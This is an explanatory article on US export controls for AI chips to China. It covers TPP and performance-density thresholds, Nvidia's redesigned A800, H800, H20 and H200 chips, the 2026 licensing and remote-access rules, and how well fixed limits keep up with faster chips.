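Under the 2022 rule, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, BIS restricted a chip only if it met both conditions. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 (312 teraFLOP/s in FP16 × 16 bits), just above the first limit. It exchanges data with other chips at 600 GB/s, counting both directions, which is exactly the second limit. The H100 is well above both limits.

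Nvidia had to lower only one of the two specifications, and it chose input/output bandwidth. The A800 and H800 contain basically the same chips as the A100 and H100 and have the same TPP, but their links run at 400 GB/s instead of 600 and 900. Slower links hinder the training of large models because the GPUs constantly exchange results, but developers can partly work around this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised how they shared the work.

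In 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. That ended exports of the A800 and H800 to China. BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, and restricted chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more. The A100, a chip from 2020, has a density of about 6.0, which is also just above the limit.

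Performance density stops firms from avoiding the TPP limit with smaller chips. Suppose a firm splits a design with a TPP of 16,000 into four chips, each with a TPP of 4,000 and a die of 200 mm². Each chip is below the TPP limit of 4,800, and a customer can buy four. But each has a performance density of 20, so the rule still covers them. To get below the density threshold of 5.92, each die would have to be larger than 676 mm², and the customer would need four dies of that size to match the original design.

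A lower tier restricts weaker chips that have either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is just outside both ranges. Its TPP is about 2,370, and its density is 2.9 if its die is the same size as the H100's.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP. But the rule no longer covered input/output bandwidth, and Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s. Nvidia also gave the H20 more memory than the H100 and higher memory bandwidth, at 4.0 TB/s compared with 3.35 TB/s.

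### How far behind are the H20 and H200?

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the H20 and H200 with the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025. They find that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. The gaps are very different when measured by other metrics.

| Metric | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second in each chip's shortest format | 47 times | 7.1 times |
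| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| FP8 speed | 15 times | 2.3 times |
| TPP per dollar | 5.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |

The TPP gaps are based on the B300's FP4 speed. A developer who trains in FP8 would see gaps of about 15 and 2.3. A developer whose model works as well in FP4 as in FP8 would see the gaps in the first row, because TPP counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation.

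The B300's advantage over the H20 is smaller in TPP per dollar than in TPP per chip because the B300 costs about 4.6 times as much. A Chinese company with enough money and electricity can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, though it pays more for the same amount of computing. Replacing the H20 with the H200 doubled the TPP such a company could buy per dollar.

Memory bandwidth matters more for running models than for training them. Suppose a model has P parameters of one byte each, and a chip works on n tokens together. In each step it loads P bytes of weights and does about 2P operations per token. If it can load and calculate at the same time, a step takes

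time = the larger of P/B and 2Pn/F

where B is the memory bandwidth and F is the speed in FLOP/s. With the published FP8 speeds and memory bandwidths, the B300's advantage over the H20 depends on n:

| Tokens processed together | B300 speed ÷ H20 speed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 15 |

With ten tokens, both chips spend most of their time waiting for memory, so the B300 is only twice as fast as the H20. The H20 would be about 20% faster than the H100. With a thousand tokens, arithmetic speed is the limit, and the B300 is 15 times as fast as the H20. Training belongs in the last row because a developer already has the whole text and can process thousands of tokens together. A company that serves many users at once can also process many tokens together, but it has to load stored data for every conversation. Because of this loading, which the formula leaves out, long conversations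 depend on memory even when there are many users.

But memory bandwidth per chip can make the gap look too small, because it leaves out the gains from FP4 and from linking 72 GPUs in a rack. Those gains helped give Blackwell its roughly tenfold lead over Hopper in tokens per dollar at ordinary chatbot speeds.

### Limits on memory

BIS first restricted memory in December 2024, when it set a limit of 2 GB/s per mm² on high-bandwidth memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that exports of HBM2, an older standard, generally still seem to be allowed, while newer standards are restricted. The limit applies only to memory sold on its own, which a Chinese firm could combine with its own processor. It didn't affect the H20, because that chip's memory is already packaged with a processor.

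In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or input/output bandwidth. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The existing limits on TPP and performance density had not covered the H20, so the government restricted it using specifications on which it was still strong.

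In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed in January. BIS now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. For other chips, it starts from a presumption of refusal. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with all its memory, whether or not that memory is in the same package.

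The two limits seem to be based on AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Its B200 exceeds both, at 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip escaped the restriction if it was below either limit, so Nvidia could lower whichever specification was easier to give up. Since January 2026, a chip has had to be below both limits to qualify. The B200 wouldn't qualify even if Nvidia cut its memory bandwidth to 6,000 GB/s, because its TPP would still be too high.

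### What applies in December 2026

The limits from 2023 still define which chips are restricted, and the January 2026 rule sets out which of those chips BIS may approve for China. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally withdraws most of a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced.

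The main change is a limit on renting chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

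Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s, 210 B300s or 86 Rubin GPUs. At 40% of peak speed, it would deliver about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year of FP16 training, just below the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The limit therefore seems reasonable for its stated purpose, since the text that Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes is about stopping Chinese companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.)

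TPP is less well suited to running models. A data centre with 760 H200s has more than twice the memory bandwidth of one with 210 B300s, though both have the same TPP.

The limit on renting is also far lower than the quantities BIS has let Chinese companies buy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Each company's chips total 158 million TPP, 13 times the amount that would require a licence in a foreign data centre. The difference is partly deliberate, because BIS reviews each purchase in advance and attaches conditions to it.

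Sales have since stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them.

### Fixed limits and faster chips

The limit of 4,800 TPP has not changed since 2022, but the best chips have improved greatly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the rules cover most Nvidia data-centre GPUs released since 2020 but none from before 2019.

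| Chip | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | Multiple of 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,840 | 3.3 | 0.75 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| B300 (2025) | 56,000 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 29 | 6.7 |

The published gaps of 23.6 and 3.54 are already out of date. Rubin has 59 times the TPP of the H20 and 8.8 times that of the H200. From the A100 to Rubin, the highest TPP grew by 74% a year. If that growth continued and China could buy nothing better than the H200, the gap would return to 23.6 in less than two years.

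Much of this comes from shorter number formats and extra dies, as with the growth rates that vendors advertise. A fixed TPP limit therefore tightens faster for developers who can use short formats than for those who can't.

Whether a widening gap is a problem depends on the purpose of the rule. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit suits that aim, because the lead grows without any new decision. It is less suited to the aim of the H200 policy, which Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Chinese customers have less reason to stay with American chips if the ones they can buy fall further behind every year.

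A regulator can also plan for progress by writing increases into the rule. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) did this with a transistor limit that helps factories and packaging firms decide whether to treat an unfamiliar customer's chip as restricted. The basic limit was 30 billion transistors, but for chips without high-bandwidth memory it was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. That is only about 7% growth a year, while the transistor count of Nvidia's best package rose more than fourfold in four years, so even this limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips.

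### Can the regulator keep up with the designer?

A firm like Nvidia knows better than BIS what it would lose by lowering each specification. It knows which parts of a chip it can switch off, how its software can compensate and what customers will still pay for. BIS has to choose the limits first, and the firm can then look for the most useful product within them. This is legal, and the firm's customers and shareholders would expect it.

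But the redesigned H20 was a poor chip for training, which BIS had wanted to limit. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, H20 buyers got less than a fifth as much TPP per dollar as B300 buyers. The rule can count as a success if a redesigned chip keeps only the performance the regulator cares less about.

The regulator can also revise the rule. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a firm redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could still use it for AI, she would restrict it the next day. But BIS took about a year to stop exports of the A800 and H800, and more than a year to restrict the H20. Chips Nvidia had already sold stayed in China. Still, the threat of revision makes a redesign riskier, as Nvidia's $5.5 billion in expected charges shows.

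The January 2026 rule reduces the firm's advantage more. An applicant must report the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, input/output bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and explain any change since the model's launch. An independent laboratory in the United States then tests a sample from each shipment. These checks make it harder to misstate a specification, but they don't help BIS determine which specification matters most.

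Other conditions remove most of the reason to design a chip for the limit. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A firm also can't export more of a model to China and Macau than half the number it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 of a model in the United States, it could send up to 200,000 to China. A chip made for China alone, like the H20, would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero.

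Quantity limits also address a buyer's ability to combine many weak chips, which no metric for a single chip can address. But a firm has to give up American sales or increase production to use its quota, and BIS has to trust the firm's own sales data unless it checks them.

A more basic objection is that none of these gaps measures how far behind China is if Chinese firms make their own chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. They doubt that export rules can preserve a lead for long, and cite Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from other countries during the Industrial Revolution. But they also cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was only 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027. For now, the number of chips China can get probably matters more than the performance of the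 best one.

### What Nvidia and officials say about the gap

Nvidia has mostly defended its chips for China by saying that they comply with the export rule. In November 2022 it said that the A800 met the government's clear test for reduced export control and that customers couldn't program it to exceed the limit. That was true, but the claim was about input/output bandwidth, and the A800 still had all of the A100's TPP. Nvidia doesn't seem to have said publicly which metric best shows the gap between its Chinese and American products.

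In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China because of the chip's memory and input/output bandwidth. In July, when the administration was preparing to allow sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would be getting Nvidia's fourth-best chip. That ranking makes the H20 sound safely outdated, but it doesn't show whether the chip is half as good as Nvidia's best or a twentieth as good.

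For the H200, BIS used both TPP and memory bandwidth, which is better than using either alone. Kessler said in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". In July he told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), so by then he was also describing the policy by quantity.

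Both sides of the argument over H200 exports can find a metric that supports their case. Those in favor of the sales can point out that the best American chip of 2025 has 3.54 times the H200's TPP, or cite Huang's claim that Blackwell generates up to 50 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper. Opponents can reply that the same American chip has only 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth. Nvidia's usual marketing helps those in favor, because the more a new generation seems to improve on the old one, the less harmful exporting the old one seems.
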